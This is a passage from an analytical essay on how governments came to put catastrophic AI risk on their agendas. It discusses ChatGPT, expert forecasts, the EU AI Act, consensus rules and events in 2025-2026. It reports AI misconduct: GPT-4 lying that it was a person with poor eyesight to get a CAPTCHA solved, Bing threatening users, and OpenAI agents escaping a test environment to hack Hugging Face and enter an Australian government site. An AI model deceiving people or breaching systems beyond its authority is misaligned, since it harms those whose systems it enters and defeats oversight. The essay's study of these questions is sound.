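| Access | Approved developers until November 2021, then open sign-up | Open sign-up | Paying ChatGPT users; users of Microsoft's Bing |
| Price | About 6 US cents for 750 words | Free | $20 a month, or free through Bing |
| Interface | Software connection or a developers' text box | Conversation | Conversation |
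| Users | "Tens of thousands" of developers by March 2021 | An estimated 100 million a month by January 2023 | No separate count |
| Press | Technology pages and some opinion columns | Front pages in many countries | Front pages, then the letter asking for a pause |
| Competing crises | First wave of COVID-19 | War in Ukraine, inflation | War in Ukraine, inflation |

ChatGPT was much more capable than the original GPT-3, so officials were reacting to more than a better interface. But OpenAI had already offered developers models of similar quality. Jan Leike, who worked on ChatGPT, told *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023 that the same basic models had been available for almost a year before its release. No intergovernmental body seems to have taken up catastrophic AI risk during that year. The November 2022 release brought fairly little change in capability but rapid changes in price, interface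 and the number of users.

Free access alone was not enough. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta put Galactica, a model for scientific writing, online for anyone to try. It produced convincing nonsense, including invented references, and Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days. ChatGPT also made things up, but it was pleasant to use and useful for many everyday tasks.

The pandemic could easily explain why officials missed GPT-3 in 2020, but it is a weaker explanation for the next two years. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021, the same month UNESCO's member states adopted its recommendation on AI ethics. ChatGPT got officials' attention a year later, even though they were also dealing with the war in Ukraine and high inflation.

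The press connected GPT-3 with human extinction in September 2020, when *The Guardian* published an essay that its editors had assembled from eight GPT-3 drafts. The editors had asked the model to persuade readers that AI was harmless, and their instructions included Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of the human race. The essay was widely read but had no visible effect on diplomacy.

### How a text predictor became a chatbot

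GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued a text instead of answering it. When OpenAI prompted it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced more requests, such as one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable prediction, since a page with one such request may well be a list of them. Experienced users learned to write the beginning of a document that would go on to contain the answer they wanted, but a busy official was unlikely to do this.

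In January 2022 OpenAI described a way of training models to follow instructions:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate scoring program that predicted which answers people would prefer.
3. OpenAI repeatedly adjusted the model so that its answers would get higher scores from that program.

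This training made the answers much more useful. People preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT for conversation. A minister could now type a question about fisheries policy in ordinary language and get a fluent, though not always correct, answer in seconds.

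Some of the people who developed this method were worried about losing control of AI. Paul Christiano, who later advised Britain's AI taskforce, led a 2017 paper on training systems from human preferences. He and his colleagues saw it partly as research on making AI do what people want. Their work also helped to create ChatGPT, which made governments notice AI.

### Whether experts saw it coming

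*Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt 2022) is the best record of a failure to forecast AI progress. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues had commissioned the forecasts in 2021. One forecast was for MATH, a test made up of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9 per cent of them. Someone had told the research group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

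Professional forecasters competed for prizes by giving probabilities for the best score on each of four tests in June 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

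The results for mathematics and exam questions fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent confidence ranges. Progress was slower than they expected only on altered images, the only one of the four tests that measures robustness. These forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average prize was small. But Steinhardt had also paid a well-regarded forecasting group about $2,500 to predict the best mathematics score in 2026. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50.3 per cent, and a Google model reached that level four years early.

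Steinhardt thought AI researchers would probably have done worse, though he had no written predictions from them to check. A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that AI specialists who had given formal probabilities in a 2022 tournament looked more accurate than the generalists who took part. Writing down a number may improve people's forecasts, so an official who only chatted to researchers at a conference could have heard worse estimates than the same researchers would have given in writing. The forecasting site Metaculus settled Barnett's question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) at 94.8 per cent, the best score by the start of 2025.

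Google announced its mathematics result on 30 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. The result was a large and well-documented surprise to experts, but it did not put catastrophic AI risk on intergovernmental agendas, because diplomats do not follow scores on mathematics tests.

In surveys of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others a similar question about automating every occupation. It fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average probability reached 50 per cent.

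| Year of survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 survey is the most revealing because it took place two years after GPT-3 and just before ChatGPT. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed since the 2016 survey. AI Impacts first gave the new date as 2059 and later corrected it to 2060, so the typical forecast had moved only one or two years earlier. An official who consulted these researchers in the summer of 2022 would have heard nearly the same date as in 2016.

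The forecast date then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed researchers from six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but this seems to have made little difference. The wording of the question mattered more. Respondents asked to name a year for each probability gave an even chance within 17 years, while those asked to name a probability for each year put it at 34 years. But AI Impacts used both versions in every survey, so the wording cannot explain the change, and even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

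Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. On the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers expected AI to succeed one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks their forecast became later. They may have revised their general view of AI more than their knowledge of what it could do. They had also read about ChatGPT in the newspapers, and the open letters on AI risk had come out a few months before the survey.

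Another reason for caution is that respondents to the latest survey put the dates for tasks and occupations more than 50 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that experts have no track record of predicting general AI, because it has not arrived yet. These surveys are better evidence of what researchers believed than of when general AI will arrive.

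Some experts had expected faster progress. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom that the White House cited in 2016, respondents gave an even chance that machines could do most human professions by 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. That was an easier target than doing every task, and some respondents had attended conferences on general AI. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for Open Philanthropy, moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A government that consulted people like her would have heard a very different answer from one that consulted typical researchers, and before 2023 it would have had no easy way to tell who was right.

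### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. One of his reasons was that thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it, which human brains cannot do. He was also impressed by a Google model that could explain jokes. Google had announced it in April 2022, so at least part of his change of mind was based on evidence that AI researchers had before the public saw ChatGPT.

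In March 2023 Yoshua Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause, and he later said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider. International Business Times Australia quotes him as saying that researchers had expected AI of this kind "in decades or centuries", but that it might take only a few years. Bengio presumably knew as much about GPT-3 as almost anyone outside OpenAI, so his reaction suggests that ChatGPT could surprise even people who had been paying attention.

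Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He saw the same models but did not conclude that general AI was near or that it threatened humanity. Experts therefore had no established consensus for officials to discover in 2023. A minority of specialists had already revised their views, but many others, including some of the best known, were doing so at about the same time as governments.

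### How much one demonstration should change a belief

The same demonstration can reasonably change one person's mind much more than another's. Suppose an official who has never used a language model thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that general AI is near, say within ten years. She then tries ChatGPT. Suppose also that a chatbot this good is four times likelier to exist if general AI is near than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability on new evidence, gives her new estimate:

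1. A 5 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 19.
2. Multiplying the odds by four makes them 4 to 19.
3. Odds of 4 to 19 are a chance of 4 in 23, or about 17 per cent.

A researcher who also began at 5 per cent raised his estimate to 17 per cent after trying GPT-3 in 2020. He has already seen most of what ChatGPT can do, so he considers its abilities only slightly more likely if general AI is near than if it is not, perhaps 1.2 times. His odds go from 4:19 to 4.8:19, which raises his estimate only from about 17 to 20 per cent, while the official's has more than tripled. If people start asking for briefings when they think the chance is above 10 per cent, the researcher would have asked in 2020, but the official would ask only after ChatGPT.

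These numbers are all invented, and the figure of four is especially open to dispute. Someone who agrees with LeCun might say that fluent writing is equally likely whether general AI is near or far, because a program can imitate text without understanding the world. The figure would then be one, and the official should stay at 5 per cent. An enthusiast might choose ten, which would raise the official's estimate to about 34 per cent.

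The example also fits the surveys badly. If most AI researchers had drawn the lesson from GPT-3 in 2020, their forecast dates should have moved by 2022 and changed little in 2023, but the opposite happened. Perhaps many of them worked on other kinds of AI and had hardly used GPT-3. Or perhaps GPT-4, released only three and a half months after ChatGPT, was itself strong new evidence. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth. A later analysis argued that GPT-4's rank was considerably lower, but the improvement was still large.

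More recent surveys suggest that non-experts tend to expect less from AI than experts do. Portfolio reports a panel in which the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of forecasts. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. Officials may be better informed than the general public, but few are AI specialists.

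A lag of this kind can turn steady progress into a sudden change in attention. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. They found that AI was improving gradually across many tasks, with few sudden jumps. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, for example, its success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in mid-2024 to over 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. Their data begin after ChatGPT's release, so they do not show that progress was equally smooth between 2020 and 2022. But if it was even roughly as smooth, people who checked only when a new product reached the front pages would still have seen a jump.

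### The EU Council and general-purpose AI

GPT-3 did influence one group of governments, the European Union. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that would regulate AI systems mainly according to their intended purpose. It classed a program for sorting job applications as high-risk, for example, but not a spam filter. But a model like GPT-3 has no single purpose, so its developer may not know whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or to reject job applicants.

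Member states negotiated their version of the law in the Council of the EU, where ministers from each government meet. In November 2021, Slovenia, which chaired the talks in the second half of that year, added a provision on "general purpose AI systems" that largely exempted their developers unless they offered a system for a use that the law covered. France took over the chair and in May 2022 instead proposed duties for developers whose general-purpose systems might end up in high-risk products. The Czech government then drafted a compromise that would apply some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems but leave the Commission to work out the details later. Ambassadors approved it on 18 November 2022, 12 days before ChatGPT appeared, and ministers adopted it on 6 December.

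At least some officials had therefore understood without ChatGPT that large language models were different from earlier AI, and had put this into a text negotiated by governments. But "general-purpose" AI in this sense is not general AI, and the main argument was about responsibility. For example, a small company whose recruitment tool discriminates may not be able to inspect the model if someone else built it, let alone fix it. Extinction and loss of control had no obvious place in that discussion, even though the Future of Life Institute was among the organisations lobbying on the subject.

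The final law of 2024, by contrast, has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and its preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among their possible risks. Governments had been negotiating the same law since before ChatGPT, so the change is unusually good evidence that officials came to see the danger differently in 2023. It does not show whether the cause was ChatGPT itself or the warnings that followed it.

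### Why officials discussed extinction as well as cheating and jobs

Most of the early reaction to ChatGPT had nothing to do with extinction. Schools in New York City blocked it in January 2023 because they feared cheating. At the end of March, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. When G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May, they set up a process on generative AI and suggested that it discuss copyright, transparency and disinformation. Although their governments had all seen ChatGPT, these topics were much like those of the principles era.

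*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in Swedish newspapers. It identified 74 opinion articles published from January 2000 to October 2023 that were really about AI. Three researchers classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, such as unreliable facial recognition, 11 as mainly about long-term risks, meaning hypothetical or existential ones, and 32 as not mainly about risk. Articles on short-term risk increased most after ChatGPT, while those on long-term risk rose more modestly.

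Academics wrote most of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and politicians wrote none. One mathematician wrote four of the 11. Computer scientists wrote mainly about short-term risks and contributed none of the long-term articles. The study covers only 74 articles from one country, Sweden, and it looks at opinion pages rather than a government's agenda. Still, it suggests that ChatGPT prompted people to write about AI in general, and that a few academics added extinction to the discussion with arguments they had made before.

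Researchers who study agendas often find that news about a technology comes in bursts. Bruinsma and colleagues cite work showing that coverage of generative AI peaked around major breakthroughs and policy debates. They also cite an earlier study of mostly American news, in which mentions of AI's risks fell in 2020 and 2021. GPT-3 therefore does not seem to have caused a similar burst of concern.

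ChatGPT made it easier to go from worrying about student cheating to worrying about extinction. Someone who had asked the same program for a poem, a tax explanation and a piece of computer code could easily imagine general AI. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, about a decade before many experts had expected. DeepMind estimated that more than 200 million people watched. Governments took AI more seriously as an industry afterwards, but AlphaGo could only play Go, and viewers could not try it.

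ChatGPT's successors also misbehaved in public. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an early version of GPT-4, threatened some users and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described a test in which outside researchers had the model try to get a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. Neither episode was dangerous, and the researchers had helped the model with the task, but journalists writing about loss of control now had real examples to use.

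The companies encouraged the connection too. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an essay on preparing for general AI that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world". He and leaders of two rival companies, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, then signed the extinction statement, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* notes. An official who had just been impressed by ChatGPT would naturally give some weight to what its makers said about the next version, even if she suspected them of advertising.

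In the Bayesian example, the official can also become more worried about catastrophe without changing her view of how dangerous general AI is. Suppose she thinks general AI would have a one in 20 chance of being catastrophic if it came within ten years. Trying ChatGPT then raises her estimate of such a catastrophe from one in 400 to about one in 115. Researchers likewise expected general AI sooner in 2023, while their typical estimate of the chance of catastrophe did not change. But the official will make this calculation only if she has heard the argument that general AI might be catastrophic, which ChatGPT did not provide.

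### Surprise and the four facts

Until late 2022, few officials had used an AI system that seemed general, so surprise helps explain why they left catastrophic risk off their agendas. It explains less about better-informed officials such as the EU Council's negotiators, who knew about GPT-3's successors and still regulated them as products.

The exceptions are a problem for this explanation because most of them came before GPT-3, and all of them happened without a product that millions of people had tried. Bostrom and Tegmark spoke in New York in 2015, and the Brussels expert group argued over general AI in 2018 and 2019. AlphaGo's victory may have encouraged Delvaux, whose draft for the European Parliament followed two months later, in May 2016, but people had already been asking for rules on robots. GPT-3 may have influenced the British strategy of 2021.

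Surprise explains the timing better than the other explanations so far, because the warnings were almost a decade old but officials' experience of AI changed within months. Surprise also explains why a small improvement in the underlying model could have such a large effect on governments. It does not by itself explain why Britain called a summit on catastrophic risks while the G7 began with copyright and disinformation.

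A surprise can also reduce concern, as one did in 2025. According to Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of an article for *MIT Technology Review*, many people had expected GPT-5 to be a large step towards general AI. When OpenAI released it that August, it did very well on standard tests but disappointed people because of technical problems and high expectations. Two of President Trump's AI advisers then said that the predictions of doom had been wrong. In the Bayesian example, if such a disappointment is half as likely when general AI is near as when it is not, the official's estimate falls from 17 per cent to about 10, even though the new model is better than the one that alarmed her.

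But GPT-5 cannot have started the decline, because governments had already turned towards opportunity and competition at the Paris summit in February. There had been a different surprise in January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched leading American ones, apparently at a much lower cost. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. American officials had again learned that AI was advancing faster than they thought, and this time they mostly concluded that their country should develop it faster too.

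In the summer of 2026, AI's behaviour caused more surprise than its abilities. Insider.gr reports that OpenAI's agents had done their hacking during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. A few weeks later OpenAI released a new model, Astra, and the company's president suggested that the age of general AI might be starting. Researchers disagreed about that. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers that autumn, 22 per cent said that general AI already existed and 52 per cent said that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Officials who became worried again that summer were therefore probably responding more to the hacking than to any agreement that general AI had arrived.

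## State interests and the mandates of international bodies

The earlier explanations depend on what officials knew, believed or dared to say. A rival explanation is that governments wanted AI industries, distrusted one another, and met in bodies they had set up for other purposes. Catastrophic AI risk might therefore have stayed off their agendas even if every minister had accepted Bostrom's arguments.

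The argument has four premises:

1. Governments expected large economic and military gains from AI, and each feared that rivals would get them first.
2. Talks on loss of control might lead to limits on the most capable systems, which would cost the leading countries most.
3. No international body was responsible for the danger, so no delegation or secretariat had a duty to raise it.
4. In most of these bodies, one determined member could keep a subject out of an agreed text.

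On this account, interests made governments unwilling to raise the risk, and mandates and consensus rules gave them an easy way to avoid it.

### Whose job it was

| Body | Purpose | Nearest opening for loss of control | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Growth, employment and trade | Product safety; studies of large future shocks | Agreement of all members, though one may abstain |
| UNESCO | Education, science and culture | Ethics of science; duties to future generations | Majority vote is possible, but members usually seek consensus |
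| Council of Europe | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The right to life | Voting is possible, but members usually seek consensus |
| Weapons talks in Geneva | Limits on certain conventional weapons | Weapons that nobody can stop | Consensus |

The mandate argument is strongest for the weapons talks. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the convention under which they are held deals only with conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or indiscriminate harm. The risk of general AI escaping from a company's servers would have fallen outside that mandate.

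The OECD had more freedom to consider catastrophic risks. It had commissioned Chapman's paper on asteroids for a 2003 workshop, and in 2011 it published a study of global shocks that included pandemics and solar storms. But its work on AI belonged to a committee on the digital economy. The delegates came mainly from ministries of economics and communications, and few would have considered human survival part of their job.

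UNESCO's members endorsed the survival of humanity as a goal in their 1997 declaration on responsibilities to future generations, which has an article on the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". A delegate could have cited that article in the later talks on AI ethics without stretching UNESCO's mandate.

The Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence, which ruled out military AI, but the right to life is central to its work. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, because officials had known of the danger and not done enough about it. A lawyer could have used that case to argue that states must guard against dangerous AI, but the judges had an expert report on the methane, and nothing comparable existed for general AI.

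Mandates therefore allowed discussion of catastrophic AI risk, except perhaps in Geneva. They had more effect by determining which officials came to the meetings and what those officials thought they were there to do.

### Who could have tabled loss of control

Any UN member can propose an item for the General Assembly's agenda, and the Assembly decides by majority whether to include it. In 1988 Malta, which had about 350,000 people, proposed an item on the global climate. The Assembly adopted a resolution that December, although scientists still disagreed about much of the evidence. Georgia, which had hosted Bostrom and Tegmark in 2015, could have proposed an item on AI in the same way.

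A government could have raised catastrophic AI risk under an existing agenda item without requesting a new one. From 2017, India sponsored resolutions in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on the role of science and technology in international security, a subject that clearly included AI.

States could also have raised the subject at the Security Council. Its 15 members take turns to preside for a month, and the president can propose a meeting under the broad heading "Maintenance of international peace and security". Adopting the agenda takes nine votes, and the veto does not apply. Britain presided in February 2021 and held a debate on climate change and security. It presided again in April 2022, seven months after its AI strategy had mentioned non-aligned general AI, but held no meeting on the subject. Russia had invaded Ukraine only weeks earlier, which was a good reason not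 to hold one that month. Britain next presided in July 2023, when it called the Council's first meeting on AI.

The Security Council met under the same heading in September 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Before the meeting, a European diplomat said that the risk of AI escaping control in ways that threaten security fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" (The Straits Times, *AI leaders to brief UN*). The diplomat was referring to algorithms that start a war, a narrower worry than extinction. But the Council's mandate dates from 1945, so if the subject fell within it in 2026, it also did in 2016.

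### What consensus does to a proposal

The weapons conference of November 2026 shows in detail how a consensus rule weakens a text. All 128 parties to the convention had to agree. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the week:

1. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028.
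2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed words. One suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate".
3. On Friday afternoon the text referred to a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
4. At about two on Saturday morning it called on states to negotiate "an instrument", with no decision on whether this would be binding, but still with "prohibitions and restrictions".
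5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he has a reason to blame the rule. But the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports the same outcome. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

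Russia took most of the blame, but other countries had doubts too. The United States also resisted binding rules, and Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, citing a report in *The Guardian*, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. When one state is sure to object, others don't have to voice their own reservations.

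This partly supports the explanation, because governments that fought all night over a single verb for fear of where it might lead might well resist a harmless-sounding item on loss of control for the same reason. But by then they had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the same consensus rule and despite the same objections, so consensus can keep a text weak without keeping the subject off the agenda. There is also plenty of evidence of blocked proposals on autonomous weapons, but nobody seems to have found a blocked proposal on loss of control from before 2023.

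Under majority voting, a single objector cannot block a text. Days after the weapons conference, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions. The draft, which Russia proposed according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The United States and the European Union objected. A text on AI can thus pass over the objections of the country that leads in building it, but that country is unlikely to pay the text much attention.

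### What governments wanted from AI

From 2017 governments published national strategies for AI, most of them plans to build an industry.

| Country | Date | Main ambition |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | March 2017 | C$125 million for research and talent |
| China | July 2017 | World leadership by 2030, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan |
| France | March 2018 | About €1.5 billion of public money by 2022 |
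| Germany | November 2018 | About €3 billion by 2025, and a brand, "AI Made in Germany" |
| United States | February 2019 | An executive order on "maintaining American leadership" |
| Britain | September 2021 | To become a "global AI superpower" within ten years |

In 2017, G7 ministers expected AI to bring "immense benefits to our economies and societies" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). In 2018, G7 leaders mentioned safety and misuse but promised only to encourage industry to deal with them.

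Governments' ambitions in AI did not always keep them from mentioning its risks. Britain wrote about non-aligned general AI in the same document that announced its plan to become an AI superpower. China's 2017 plan called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, although it did not discuss extinction.

Rivalry gave governments another reason to avoid limits on AI. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In March 2021 an American commission, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared to compete with China in AI. It asked for $32 billion a year of non-military research funding by 2026 and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. But the G7 had already left out catastrophic risk when it took up AI in 2016, before most of this rhetoric.

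*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two governments that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, distrust can keep both racing even when both would prefer to stop. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based rather loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

A simplified version also assumes that the two powers are evenly matched, that winning safely is worth 1 and losing 0, and that a catastrophe hurts both equally. In this version, a power that races always beats one that pauses, and if both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the average result for the first power.

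| Choices | If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good | If it is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.30 | −0.45 |
| Both race | 0.125 | −0.025 |

If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the first power does better by racing whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both race and each gets 0.125, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. If a catastrophe is three times as bad, pausing is better if the rival pauses but racing is still better if the rival races, so each has to trust the other to pause. Pausing becomes the better response to a rival that pauses when a catastrophe is about 2.3 times as bad.

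The value of winning is the same in both columns, and only the estimate of the catastrophe differs. This is a problem for an explanation that claims not to depend on what governments believe. A government that has never thought about loss of control in effect counts its harm as zero, and will race without hesitation.

The paper by Roussel and colleagues has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their model is also about pausing AI development, which is expensive. Asking a UN official for a report takes almost no money or effort and gives a rival no advantage, so the AI race cannot easily explain why nobody asked for one.

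### Companies and voluntary principles

Companies had an interest in keeping rules voluntary. In a 2019 paper on AI governance, Google argued that existing law, together with rules that companies set themselves or designed with governments, would be enough in most cases. Industry also had many seats on bodies such as the European Commission's expert group on AI. Companies sometimes asked for laws, as Microsoft did in 2018 for facial recognition, but only on particular uses of AI.

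This explains why the principles were not binding, but not why they left out catastrophic risk. A voluntary principle about keeping advanced AI under control would have burdened companies no more than one about fairness, and OpenAI had published nearly the same principle in its own charter.

The best evidence that industry changed a government's position comes from after 2022. In May 2022 France had proposed duties for developers of general-purpose AI. Mistral, a French company founded the next spring, raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the costs of the AI Act could kill the company. Late that year, although French officials knew more about AI than they had in 2022, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models and argued for self-regulation instead. Kraus points out that this reversal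 came about 18 months after France's proposal and a year before Donald Trump's re-election.

France's new interest in an AI company led it to oppose a binding law, but it was still willing to discuss catastrophic risk and signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023.

### The pandemic and American policy as other causes

The COVID-19 pandemic probably does little to explain why catastrophic AI risk was nearly absent from intergovernmental agendas. The near-absence began four years earlier, and the Global Partnership, UNESCO and the Council of Europe all continued their work on AI during the pandemic. The G7 did cancel its 2020 summit, and for months diplomats could meet only online, which probably prevented a few informal conversations about catastrophic AI risk. But the pandemic also made some officials more interested in extreme risks, as *Our Common Agenda* showed, and may have led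 them to include a paragraph or two on AI.

American hostility to international bodies is a stronger explanation. During Trump's first term, the United States left or moved to leave the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization, the UN Human Rights Council and several other arrangements. It also stayed out of the Global Partnership on AI at first because officials feared heavy regulation, then joined in 2020, partly to counter China. A government that wanted to add a difficult subject to an intergovernmental text on AI in those years had to expect opposition from the United States.

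Catastrophic AI risk stayed off intergovernmental agendas before and after Donald Trump's first term, though that term, from 2017 to 2021, may have made things worse. Barack Obama, in office in 2016, and Joe Biden, in office from 2021, were both friendly to international cooperation. Under Biden, G7 leaders endorsed the Global Partnership on AI in 2021 and 2022 but did not make AI a central subject at either summit.

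### The fall in attention in 2025

The G7's record after 2022 is a good test of whether mandates and consensus rules kept catastrophic AI risk off agendas, because its members and methods hardly changed. In 2023 it produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which included testing for models that copy themselves. In June 2025 its leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, as Kraus found, does not contain the word "safety". The risks it mentions are strain on power grids and exclusion from the benefits of AI. The G7 took up catastrophic risk and dropped it within two years, so neither its mandate nor its rules can explain the change.

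The change was already visible in Paris that February, when the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, although it was mostly about opportunity and ethics. That summer the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks included protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

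Kraus attributes the shift to Trump's return, competition with China, lobbying, and evidence that AI was useful and profitable. Some of the shift had little to do with the national interest. Many Republicans had come to regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing policies on race, gender and misinformation, and so distrusted anyone who used the phrase. The Biden administration had faced much the same rivalry with China but drew a different conclusion from it. It restricted China's access to advanced chips and also sent officials to Geneva to discuss AI with their Chinese counterparts.

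In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) suggests that policymakers in 2023 were embarrassed by "science-fiction fears" but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the vague term "AI safety" to cover ordinary dangers as well. If so, many had never accepted the argument about extinction and therefore had little to abandon in 2025. MacCarthy wanted the subject dropped, and he gives no testimony from the policymakers he describes. He hoped the Paris summit would marginalise existential risk "once and for all", but the subject was before the Security Council again 19 months later.

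### The return in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its co-founder Clément Delangue later told the Security Council, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He added that the company had used a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

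Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files, according to The Business Times. An American company's AI had entered an ally's systems without anyone ordering it to. Losing control of AI had become a small but real problem between states, as well as a predicted danger to humanity.

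Albanese spoke on 23 September, the day the Security Council met. Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called AI a possible "risk to humanity as a whole" and asked for common testing standards, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and international reporting of serious incidents. Britain said it would make AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency, and China called for stronger regulation and emergency arrangements. The United States rejected any global regulator. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

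That same week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese text, printed beside the American one in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

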